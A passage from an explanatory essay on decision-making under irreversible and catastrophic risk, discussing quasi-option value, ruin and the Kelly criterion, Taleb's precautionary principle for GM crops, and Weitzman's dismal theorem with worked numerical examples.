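Sunstein quotes three conditions from Fisher's later work. The costs or benefits must be uncertain, time must offer some prospect of reducing the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible. The third condition matters because information is a reason to wait only if it is worth more after waiting than after approving. Fisher and Hanemann therefore compare its value after each choice. If the official can fully reverse an approval, learning is worth 6 after either choice, so the difference is zero. If approval is permanent, learning is worth 6 only if the official waits, so the difference is 6.

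Fisher and Hanemann also state that their model assumes information arrives as time passes or from separate research, whatever the official chooses. If the only way to learn about a technology is to use it, an official who waits will know no more a year later. Waiting in the example would then be worth 1, less than the 2 from permanent approval, so there would be no case for delay unless a small trial could supply the answer.

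The information doesn't need to be very good to justify waiting. Suppose research in the first period exposes a share *s* of bad technologies and never condemns a good one. Waiting is then worth 1 + 6*s*, which is more than the 2 from permanent approval if the research catches over a sixth of the bad ones. The information also doesn't need to come quickly. If the technology would be in use for ten periods instead of two, permanent approval would be worth 10. Waiting eight periods to learn the truth for certain would still be worth 14, although waiting nine would be worth only 7.

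These figures show how strong the argument can be, and also how easily someone could abuse it, since an official can always claim that more information is coming. The OECD chapter says that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. Anyone who wants to postpone an approval should therefore be able to name the research that will resolve it and say roughly when that research will finish.

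Keeping a choice open can also be a disadvantage. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. A regulator who expects heavy lobbying may do better with a firm rule than with the freedom to reconsider every year.

### Does more uncertainty call for more caution?

For a yes-or-no decision about an irreversible step, expecting to learn more later is a reason to be more cautious today, but knowing less now is not necessarily one. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares two people with the same beliefs today, one of whom expects better information before the next decision. If the person who expects less information would hold off on an irreversible step, so would the other, because better information makes waiting more valuable but adds no value to a choice that can't be changed.

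The answer is less clear when people choose an amount. Epstein first considers a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways. As intuition suggests, a planner who expects to learn more paves less. But someone who expects to learn more about investment returns may save either more or less. They have a reason to save more while they wait, because money spent today is gone. But better information will also help them invest more wisely, so they can expect to be better off later and have less need to save. In Epstein's model, either effect can be larger, depending on how strongly people dislike risk.

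*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies this to a product that may turn out to be toxic and whose harm builds up with use, as with carbon dioxide. It compares two economies that face the same risk, but scientists in one will learn more about it before the next decision. The prospect of better science is sure to reduce consumption today only if people's "prudence" is at least twice their risk aversion.

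If *v* is the welfare from consumption, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how much people save to guard against future risks. Economists often assume a form of *v* in which these equal γ/*x* and (γ + 1)/*x*, where *x* is consumption and γ is a constant. The condition that prudence exceeds twice risk aversion then becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether better science should make people more cautious now.

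Their simulations separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of expecting better information. With γ at 0.5, expecting better information cuts present consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if people can't clean up the toxic stock later. With γ at 2, expecting better information makes people consume more. Adding irreversibility reduces their consumption, but not always by enough to offset that increase. Gollier and Treich, two of these economists, conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* (2012) that the general rule "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak economic basis.

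Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that this goes too far because the conditions in the earlier papers are sufficient but not necessary, so caution may still be right where a condition fails. They also consider the real exceptions unusual and probably unimportant in practice. The two sides partly answer different questions. Gollier and colleagues want a condition that determines whether caution is right for every possible risk, while Narain and colleagues ask whether it can be right in a particular case. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* does accept that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another, which in Epstein's savings model means a high γ.

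A yes-or-no approval is usually the simpler case. An official deciding whether to allow a permanent release can rely on Epstein's first result. But an official setting a quantity, such as how many tonnes of a new pesticide farmers may use each year, can't assume that expected research is a reason to set it lower.

### Refusal can be irreversible too

Time lost to waiting can't be recovered either. Sunstein notes that if a government delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Critics of cautious regulation can fairly object that such losses, especially the deaths of patients waiting for a drug, are as permanent as any that approval would cause.

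The two-period calculation already includes the deaths caused by waiting. An official who waits gives up a 70% chance of gaining 10 in the first period, and for a medicine that gain consists largely of lives saved. Deaths caused by a bad medicine are likewise part of the loss of 20. Adding a penalty for irreversibility on either side would count the same deaths twice. The case for waiting is that permanent approval rules out a later choice that refusal usually leaves open.

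The benefits lost by waiting can still outweigh the value of deciding later. Suppose an epidemic raises the first-period gain from a good medicine from 10 to 18. Permanent approval is then worth 0.7 × 28 − 0.3 × 40 = 7.6, more than the 7 from waiting. The official should approve the medicine at once, even though approval is irreversible and waiting one period would reveal whether the medicine is good.

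Refusal can also make it impossible to approve the technology later. A small company may run out of money during a long delay, and its staff may leave for other work. If there were a 50% chance that nobody could revive the technology, waiting would be worth 3.5 instead of 7. That is still more than the 2 from approving now, but if the chance were above five-sevenths, the official should approve now.

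Sometimes inaction is the only irreversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann's example is a polluted lake. If a town builds a treatment plant and later finds that the lake was in no danger, it can turn the plant off. If it builds nothing, the trout may disappear and another species may replace them, so that they never return even after the water clears. The reasoning that favours waiting before felling the redwoods favours acting early here. Irreversibility is therefore hard to use as an argument for an approval requirement that delays a technology for preventing permanent damage.

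Both cutting emissions and waiting to cut them can cause irreversible losses. Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued that cutting emissions now preserves the option to limit warming more cheaply later, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for so long. But the money countries spend on cleaner power plants is also hard to recover if warming turns out to be mild. Fisher wrote that it isn't clear in the abstract whether these two kinds of irreversibility together favor investing sooner or later. Sunstein thinks the losses from warming are serious enough to justify the investment. Since there are irreversible losses on both sides, his conclusion depends on a judgment about how large and how likely the losses are.

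Sunstein describes a similar problem in American courts. Some used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, so they would usually halt a project whose sponsors had broken environmental law. They made an exception when halting the project would itself do irreparable damage. For example, a court would not close a logging road if that kept crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests. The Supreme Court later rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on each side.

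The people who benefit from waiting are often not the ones harmed by it. Sunstein observes that some risks of genetic engineering are irreversible, while its benefits are likely to be greatest in poor countries. A rich country that delays a new crop loses little and keeps its options open, but a farmer in a poor country may lose several harvests to the same delay. The expected value of waiting doesn't show who bears those losses.

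### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable things

Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of irreversible harm. The first is lost flexibility, which Arrow, Fisher and Henry analysed. The second is the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a species of tiger. People who mourn a wild river don't think an artificial channel of the same size would make up for it, and they don't value the river the way they value money.

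Either kind of loss can occur without the other. A company that buys a specialised machine loses flexibility because it can't get its money back, but the machine can be replaced. If a dam is certain to wipe out the last population of a fish, and biologists already know everything relevant about it, the quasi-option value of waiting is zero. Someone who opposes the dam because the loss is irreversible must mean "irreversible" in the second sense.

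Irreplaceable things still have finite value. Sunstein points out that people will pay only so much to protect an endangered species, and that officials can't avoid pricing such things, at least implicitly. Sunstein also admits that this second meaning doesn't translate into any particular rule. In the threshold formula, irreplaceability mainly raises *L* and makes it harder to estimate. It also weakens the usual reply that the winners could compensate the losers, because no payment replaces what the losers lost.

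The two meanings therefore support different decisions. Lost flexibility is a reason to postpone approval only while useful information is still coming. Irreplaceability is a reason for a lower threshold even after the research is complete. It can also apply to refusal, since lives lost to a delay are irreplaceable too.

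## Ruin and repeated gambles

Ruin is a loss after which no further gains or decisions are possible. A gambler who can't borrow is ruined by losing everything, and a species by going extinct. Mathematicians call ruin an absorbing state, meaning one that a process can enter but never leave. A loss can be permanent without being ruin. For example, a country that permanently loses a forest can still decide what to do with its rivers, and may decide better because of what happened to the forest.

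A ruined society loses everything it would otherwise have gained later. Suppose a society's future is worth 1,000 and a new technology would add 10. If the only danger is ruin, the approval threshold is a ruin probability of 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1%. If the society's future is worth 5,000, the threshold for the same gain falls to about 0.2%, because the society has more to lose.

### How small risks add up

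Suppose a society approves 100 technologies, each with an independent 1% chance of ruin. Its chance of surviving them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%, although an official reviewing any one of them would see a 99% chance of safety. If each technology instead had a 1% chance of a recoverable loss of 10 units, the expected total loss would be 10 units, and the society could keep the gains from the technologies that worked.

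To have a 90% chance of surviving 100 technologies, a society would have to hold the risk of ruin from each to about 0.1%. An official who sets a limit for one technology therefore needs some idea of how many others will follow.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that anyone who keeps accepting a tiny chance of ruin will eventually be ruined. If the risk is one in 10,000 at each exposure, the chance of survival falls below half after about 6,900 exposures. The paper concludes that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable."

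Ruin is certain in the long run only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. If the first technology has a 1% chance of ruin and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many there are. A society that learns to make its technologies safer quickly enough can keep approving them and probably survive.

A good record is weak evidence that the risks are small. A society facing a 1% risk from each of 100 technologies would still have a 37% chance of getting through them unharmed. Taleb and colleagues compare people who rely on such a record to someone who thinks Russian roulette is safe because the last shot didn't kill anyone.

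### The Kelly criterion

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler with $100 can bet on heads at even money again and again. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much to stake on favourable bets like this. If the gambler stakes a share *f* of the money each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*. In a long series about 60% of the bets win, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

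0.6 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. The gambler should stake 20% each time, and the money will then grow by about 2% per bet in the long run. Here is how three stakes compare after ten bets:

| Share staked each time | Expected money | Median result | Chance of ending below $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $148 | $122 | 37% |
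| 50% | $259 | $71 | 62% |
| 100% | $619 | $0 | 99.4% |

A gambler starts with $100 and makes ten even-money bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. Staking everything each time multiplies expected wealth about sixfold, but the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and ending with $102,400, and otherwise ends with nothing. A gambler who stakes 20% of current wealth each time and loses all ten bets still has about $11 and can keep playing. One who stakes half each time never loses everything, but the median result is less than $100, even though every bet is favourable.

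For *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey let 61 finance students and young investment professionals bet on such a coin. They found that 28% of the players went bust and 18 players bet everything on a single flip. Only five said they had heard of the Kelly criterion.

Some of the large bets may have been reasonable. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan 2016) shows that it can be rational to stake everything in the game if the player has money outside it. Someone with $25 in the game and $100 at home who bets the $25 on one flip is risking 20% of their wealth, the fraction Kelly advised. This justification doesn't extend to a civilization, which has no wealth outside the game.

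### What the 20% depends on

One justification for the Kelly stake is that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, in which case staking 20% gives the highest expected welfare even for a single bet. The other is that the gambler wants the fastest long-run growth. Over a long enough series of bets, someone who always stakes 20% will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who always stakes a different share.

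A gambler may reject both reasons. If welfare rises in proportion to wealth, staking everything gives the highest expected welfare, even though the gambler will almost certainly go broke. If welfare is the square root of wealth, as in the earlier example of national income, the best stake is 38%.

The rule against ever staking everything also depends on the logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The square root falls only to zero, so a gambler with square-root welfare who had to choose between betting everything at even money and not betting at all should bet if the chance of winning were above 71%. Few people would accept a 29% chance of extinction to double the world's income, but to explain why, they have to say how bad extinction is, which they can't learn from the Kelly formula.

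The growth argument also depends on a long series of bets. If a government faces only one choice, its luck cannot average out. But officials seldom know that a choice is the last of its kind, and the risks that each official accepts as a one-off still add up.

### Scott Alexander's bets on civilization

In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander applies this reasoning to technology. He thinks most technologies are very good bets and that blocking nuclear power was a serious mistake. Some bets will lose, but a society that keeps making them should come out well ahead if no single loss ruins it. Alexander therefore favours taking nearly every technological bet but never staking everything.

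Alexander contrasts nuclear power with AI. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well or badly, a few people die in accidents and the rest live in safety and abundance. If they try ten technologies with the same odds that kill everyone when they go badly, humanity's chance of survival is 1 in 1,024.

That result depends heavily on the even odds. If each of the ten had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be 90%, and at 0.1% it would be 99%. Alexander accepts that any technology, even the first vaccination, might have some minute chance of destroying the world, but doesn't think people should have refused to try vaccination. Someone who followed the logarithm strictly would have had to refuse, because the logarithm makes any chance of losing everything infinitely bad. Alexander's more sensible position requires treating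 ruin as a very large but finite loss, so that its probability matters.

A Kelly gambler can also choose how much to stake. A country can build one reactor, see how it performs and then build more, so it risks only a small part of what it has at a time. It can't stake only 20% of humanity on a contagious organism, because releasing a small amount doesn't limit the damage. AI research consists of many separate projects, but it resembles the reactor rather than the organism only if the damage from a failed project would stay contained.

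### A rule for ruin only

Taleb and colleagues propose a precautionary principle for these cases. Under it, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment unless there is "scientific near-certainty about its safety", and those who want to take the action must supply the proof. They count total and permanent destruction as an infinite loss, so no benefit can outweigh any chance of it.

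They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for most other risks. Their principle applies only if the harm can spread through the whole system and its distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average. Vaccines don't meet these conditions. Road accidents don't either, because one person's fatal mistake doesn't cause others to make it.

Taleb and colleagues also exempt nuclear energy in small quantities, but would apply their principle to it in large quantities. Researchers have studied meltdowns and radioactive waste at length, and the harm from local use would be much smaller than global in scale. The paper doesn't specify the threshold between small and large quantities, which matters a good deal to a country that wants to replace all its coal plants with reactors.

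Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops in any quantity, because the crops can breed with wild plants and then can't be separated from them, and because most people eat modified corn or soy in some form. They also think engineering is riskier than breeding. They argue that a harmful variety produced by slow selection tends to die out where it arose, whereas farmers can plant an engineered one across the world within a few years. If farmers all grow the same crop, a single flaw could threaten the food supply.

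### Could modified crops cause ruin?

Biologists object that this story does not plausibly explain how a global collapse would happen. Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, points out that no crop variety grows everywhere, because each must suit the local temperature, soil and day length. Adapting a crop to a new region takes far more genes than anyone has seen move between plants. Most plant diseases also need particular conditions, so a single disease is unlikely to destroy a crop worldwide.

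The neurologist Steven Novella makes a similar argument about wild ecosystems in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014). He considers invasive species much riskier than modified crops, but argues that even an ecosystem they devastate settles into a new balance and does not collapse.

The biologist Trevor Charles asked for examples of how harm might become global. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), Taleb and his co-authors cited financial crises, power failures, epidemics and a catalogue of engineered plants that had spread out of control. These examples show that failures can spread through connected systems and that modified plants can escape, but not that an escaped crop could cause the food supply or the biosphere to collapse.

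The line between breeding and engineering is also less clear than the argument requires. *Naturally transgenic plants and the need to rethink regulatory triggers in biotechnology* (Fernández Ríos, Benítez Candia and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that 5% to 10% of species in one of the main groups of flowering plants carry DNA from *Agrobacterium*, the microbe that genetic engineers often use to insert genes. The sweet potato is one of them, and its bacterial genes still work. Taleb and colleagues had already replied to this kind of evidence in 2014, arguing that natural transfers, unlike new engineered ones, had survived many generations of selection before they became common. That is a good reason to introduce a new variety slowly, whatever method produced it.

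Taleb and his co-authors' response to Charles cites a 2004 ranking of breeding and genetic engineering methods by how likely they are to have unintended genetic effects. Breeding with radiation or chemicals, which counts as conventional, ranked as the most likely. Three kinds of genetic engineering came next, but another ranked below ordinary cross-pollination. They reply that the order might differ for effects on ecosystems, which concern them more. They may be right, but then the ranking gives little support to a special rule for genetic engineering.

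Charles also objected that farmers can grow a single crop over huge areas without genetic engineering. The response agrees, but says that engineering has encouraged the practice and that such planting makes any hidden flaw more dangerous. It recommends replacing these uniform fields with more varied ones. Taleb and colleagues illustrate this danger with the nineteenth-century potato famine, which involved no engineered crops. A limit on how widely farmers plant any one variety would therefore address the danger more directly than a ban on genetic modification.

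By 2015, farmers were growing engineered crops on about 12% of the world's planted cropland. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) finds no conclusive evidence that these crops had caused environmental problems, and no sign that genetic diversity among major crop varieties had declined since 1996. It does report harm to farming from weeds that evolved resistance to the herbicide glyphosate and from a cotton pest in India that became widely resistant to two of the toxins that engineered cotton produces. It also cautions that long-term environmental changes are hard to assess.

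Two decades without ruin prove very little about a very small probability of ruin, as Taleb and colleagues would say. But they are too quick to dismiss the biological evidence, which concerns whether ruin is possible at all. They compare asking whether a risk analyst is a biologist to asking whether a roulette expert is a carpenter, but a roulette expert can't calculate the odds without knowing how many slots the wheel has. *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* accepts that a critic could refute their argument by showing that a technology has no systemic effects, and for crops, only biology can show that.

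The biologists have the better argument about the crops people grow now. The principle would apply to an engineered organism that multiplies on its own and has a known route to worldwide harm, but an organism doesn't qualify just because it is engineered.

### When refusal also risks ruin

Taleb and colleagues want people to avoid every action that could end in ruin. That isn't possible when adopting a technology and refusing it could both end in ruin. Suppose a society faces a 1% chance of extinction each decade. A new technology would halve that risk but has a one-time 0.5% chance of causing extinction itself. Refusing the technology would lower the society's chance of surviving a century from 94.6% to 90.4%.

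Taleb and colleagues distrust this kind of reasoning. They expect new interventions to bring new dangers, and would rather remove the activity that causes a threat than add a technology to counter it. They call the argument that modified crops prevent famine "a deceitful strategy", no better than urging people to escape poverty by playing Russian roulette. They blame hunger on bad policy, and calculate that the corn the United States turns into ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people.

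That answer is fair for famine, which is terrible but has not threatened to end humanity, and governments can fight it in other ways. It works less well when the existing danger could itself cause ruin and nobody can simply stop it. Natural dangers are seldom of this kind. Taleb and colleagues note that major mass extinctions come millions of years apart, so a 1% risk per decade would have to come mostly from people, for example from engineered diseases. If governments couldn't stop people from making them, a vaccine technology with a small risk of its own could be the safer choice, but its supporters would need evidence that it removes more risk than it adds.

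## Unbounded losses and very small probabilities

A ruined society loses its whole future, but an official can try to estimate the size of that loss. With some technologies, nobody can say how large the loss might be, so the approval threshold depends on the largest loss the official includes in the calculation.

Suppose every accident with a technology costs at least 1, and the chance that it costs more than *x* is 1/*x*. One accident in a hundred then costs more than 100, and one in a million costs more than a million. If an official counts every loss above a ceiling *M* as exactly *M*, the average loss is 1 + ln *M*. The 1 is the loss that every accident causes, and ln *M* is the area under the curve 1/*x* between 1 and *M*. The table compares this case with one where large losses are rarer and one where they are more common:

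| Chance that the loss exceeds *x* | Average loss, ceiling of 1,000 | Average loss, ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*x*² | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/*x* | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| 1/√*x* | 62 | 1,999 |

In the first row, the ceiling hardly affects the average loss. In the last row, raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million makes the average loss 32 times as large. If the technology's benefit is 10, this lowers the approval threshold from 14% to 0.5%, although nothing about the technology has changed. With no ceiling, the average loss in the last two rows is infinite and the threshold is zero.

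The distributions in the last two rows are heavy-tailed because extreme losses dominate the average. Economists often use "fat-tailed" more broadly, for any distribution whose tail shrinks more slowly than exponentially, including the one in the first row, so a fat tail in this sense doesn't always make the expected loss infinite.

Past accidents are a poor guide to the average loss, just as a good record is weak evidence about the chance of ruin. If losses are capped at a million, about 95% of the average loss in the last row comes from the 1% of accidents with losses above 10,000, and a short record may not include any of them.

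Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, describes a way to tell whether the ceiling matters. Suppose officials consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They can then repeat the analysis, including rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the best distance levels off, they can safely ignore even rarer ones. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best distance.

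### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that ignorance itself produces fat tails, and his main example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) was global warming. He used 22 studies to estimate a chance of about 5% that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by more than 7°C. After allowing for gases that thawing soils might release, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but his theorem doesn't depend on them.

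The theorem compares consumption today, set at 1, with an uncertain future consumption *C*. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The logarithm of *C*, written *y*, follows a bell curve. If people knew the curve's standard deviation, consumption close to zero would be so improbable that it would hardly affect the average.
2. They don't know it, and must estimate it from a limited number of observations. They therefore have to average over every standard deviation that the evidence allows, including large ones. The result is a Student-*t* distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails.
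3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the usual formula its value, called marginal utility, is *C*^−η, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, someone with a hundredth of today's consumption values an extra unit 10,000 times as much. The value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. Far enough into the tail, marginal utility grows faster than the probability shrinks. The expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite.

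Suppose the Student-*t* distribution has ten degrees of freedom, which roughly means ten observations. Moving from *y* = −20 to *y* = −40 divides the probability density by about 2,000 but multiplies marginal utility by more than 10^17. If people knew that the standard deviation was 1, the same move would divide the density by about 10^260, and the tail wouldn't matter. With more observations, losses must be larger before marginal utility rises faster than the density falls, but this still happens for any finite number of observations.

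Taken literally, this means that people today should give up any amount of consumption for one more guaranteed unit in the future. But at *y* = −20, consumption is about two billionths of today's, and everyone would have starved long before it fell that far. The infinity comes from assuming that people stay alive, and grow ever more desperate, at levels of consumption that nobody could survive.

### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

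Nordhaus agrees that rare disasters deserve attention but thinks the theorem needs two very strong assumptions. One is that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under this assumption, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

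The other assumption is that the probability of a fall in consumption declines slowly enough as the fall gets larger. In Nordhaus's simplified version, *k* measures how quickly this probability declines, and the infinity appears only if risk aversion is at least 1 + *k*. He estimated *k* from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all large falls and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, so risk aversion would have to be at least 5.2 or 3.4 respectively. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value for risk aversion. But the countries in this sample could trade with others that were doing better, or get help from them, so their falls in output can't be used to estimate how likely the whole world's consumption is to collapse.

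Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their existence would make the future look bleaker without changing what anyone should do. Similarly, in approval decisions, a possible catastrophe counts against a technology only to the extent that refusing approval makes the catastrophe less likely.

Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He accepts that anyone can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or limiting how bad an outcome can be, but argues that the result then depends on where they set the cutoff or limit, and that they have little evidence for choosing one place over another. He also doubts that people can wait and correct their course, since about 35% of the carbon dioxide they add to the air is still there a century later.

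Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities to count. Both accept that nobody knows how unlikely a collapse of civilization is. Nordhaus left it out for that reason, while Weitzman thought the same uncertainty was a reason to include it. Better climate science has narrowed the range of likely warming. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the top of its "very likely" range for a doubling of carbon dioxide at 5°C, though with less confidence than the bottom. That makes Weitzman's 7°C look high, but it doesn't settle how to treat possibilities outside the range.

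Weitzman is right that when an answer depends heavily on the ceiling, an analyst who picks one without saying so hides the most important assumption. But his theorem is a weak basis for refusing technologies in general. Weitzman asked whether it would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and admitted that he had no full answer. He wanted to judge each case by how much people already know. Unlike Taleb and colleagues, he worried little about modified crops, because natural selection has already tried countless genetic changes and few of them spread.

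### Putting a ceiling on catastrophe

Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a floor on consumption, below which everyone dies, and giving death a welfare of zero. The floor depends on the value of a statistical life, the sum people or governments pay to prevent one expected death. For individuals, he puts this at about 100 times annual consumption per person. The matching figure for a whole civilization, λ, is presumably much higher.

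If η is 2, welfare at consumption *C* is 1 + λ − 1/*C*. This equals λ today and reaches zero at a floor of 1/(1 + λ), or about 1% of today's consumption when λ is 100. To remove a probability *q* of universal death, a society should then pay up to *q*λ/(1 + *q*λ) of its consumption:

| Value of civilization, λ | To remove a 0.5% risk | To remove a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
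| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

The 83% figure is Weitzman's own example. With a ceiling in place, probability matters again, and a one-in-a-million risk no longer justifies giving up everything. But the choice of λ still determines whether avoiding a 0.5% risk justifies giving up a third of consumption or nearly all of it.

Nobody has a good method for choosing λ. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, asks whether a civilization is worth only the sum of the lives in it, and whether we can infer the value of anyone's life from the risks people accept at work or on the road. He describes a study in which Simon Dietz avoided λ by assuming that climate change could destroy at most 99% of consumption. Under business as usual, the average damage from a ton of carbon dioxide came to between $346 and $445, depending on how the model treated future generations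 and inequality. A US government estimate from the same model was about $43, though the government discounted the future more heavily. Including catastrophes thus raised the estimate a great deal, but the other assumptions still mattered, contrary to what Weitzman's theorem might suggest.

Bounded utility is a more general solution, because it limits how much any outcome can matter. If welfare can only range from 0 to 100, a one-in-a-million event can change expected welfare by at most 0.0001, however terrible it is. An official choosing between two options whose expected welfare otherwise differs by more than this can ignore the event.

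Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews criticisms of the theorem and finds only this kind convincing. Some critics tried to show that warming has a physical limit. Millner replies that consumption would reach zero at some finite temperature, while the usual climate damage formulas imply that people would still be consuming when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. Others argued that an infinite value for the first unit saved doesn't mean people should save everything, because once they have saved something, consumption can no longer fall to zero. That is correct if they have a perfectly safe way to store wealth, but Millner doubts that they do when the danger is to the whole planet.

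He then tries a welfare function that stays finite at zero consumption, with a parameter that controls how bad zero consumption is. Raising this parameter from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of a guaranteed unit in the future by a factor of about 10^8, but raising it further changes the value little. The calculation therefore works, leaving the ethical question of how badly a society should rate its own destruction.

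Surveys of what people would pay may not show whether society's losses have a limit. Millner shows that even if every person's welfare has a limit, the total for society may have none, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the sum. The usual models also leave out changes in population. If they measure average welfare among the living, a disaster that kills half of humanity and leaves the survivors as well off as before counts as no loss. Millner prefers to add up how far each person's welfare exceeds a fixed level, so that the number of people matters.

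Millner is right that the ceiling is mostly an ethical choice. An official who has to choose one should state it openly and show what the decision would be under other ceilings. If approval is right under every ceiling that reasonable people defend, their disagreement about the ceiling doesn't affect the decision.

### Tiny chances of vast benefit

Benefits can have heavy tails too. A laboratory technique might start a pandemic or prevent one that would have killed billions. Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a gain or a loss, and the size of each follows the 1/√*x* rule. If an official sets a ceiling of a million on losses and a thousand on gains, the expected value is about −968. If the official swaps the ceilings, it is about +968. If neither has a ceiling, the expected value is undefined, because calculating it means subtracting infinity from infinity. The official can't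 solve this problem by calling refusal the safe choice, because refusal gives up the same unlimited gain.

Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands the money in your wallet and threatens, without evidence, a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs losing the money. Someone who would hand over the money for this reason would also refuse if a second stranger promised an even larger reward for refusing.

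Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He accepts that the rule could prohibit almost anything if people can claim a disaster as big as they like, and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. He doesn't think the objection applies to AI, where the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

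Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give another answer in *Probing the Improbable*. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But since there is no plausible way for it to do so, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This argument lets us ignore purely imaginary dangers and benefits, but it doesn't help when there is a plausible route to both, as with the laboratory technique.

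For those cases, an official needs either evidence about which route is more likely or a limit on how much any outcome can count. Bounded utility provides the limit and treats both sides alike. But near the bottom of the scale, it gives almost no weight to the difference between a terrible catastrophe and one twice as bad, which seems wrong if the difference is four billion lives.

### Several catastrophes at once

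Refusing a dangerous technology is one way to avoid a catastrophe, but society gives up the technology's benefits. Officials usually evaluate measures to avoid catastrophes one at a time. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) argues that this approach fails when a society faces several possible catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses and climate change. Even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost, the society should not necessarily avert them all. The paper derives a rule for choosing which ones to avert.

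A society with a λ of 1,000 would pay up to 83% of its consumption to remove a single 0.5% risk of extinction, but it can't pay 83% twice out of the same income. Suppose it faces two independent risks of this size, and removing each one would cost 70% of its consumption at the time. Its expected welfare is 990.0 if it removes neither risk and 992.7 if it removes one. Removing both leaves people with only 9% of their original consumption, and expected welfare falls to 989.9, slightly lower than if it had removed neither. If two agencies each reviewed one of the risks, both would recommend removing it, and following both recommendations would leave the society worse off than doing nothing.

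Risks also affect each other's importance. If a society has a 50% chance of being wiped out by something else next year, protecting its future beyond that year from a new technology is worth only half as much. Removing the other danger makes a strict gate for the technology more valuable, provided the society can still sustain one.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Very small probabilities usually come from a chain of reasoning, since nobody can count accidents that have never happened. The reasoning may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that when a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

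P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report's estimate of the chance of disaster is one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw adds about one in a million to the total risk. The total is then about a thousand times the report's estimate, and making that estimate even smaller would barely change it.

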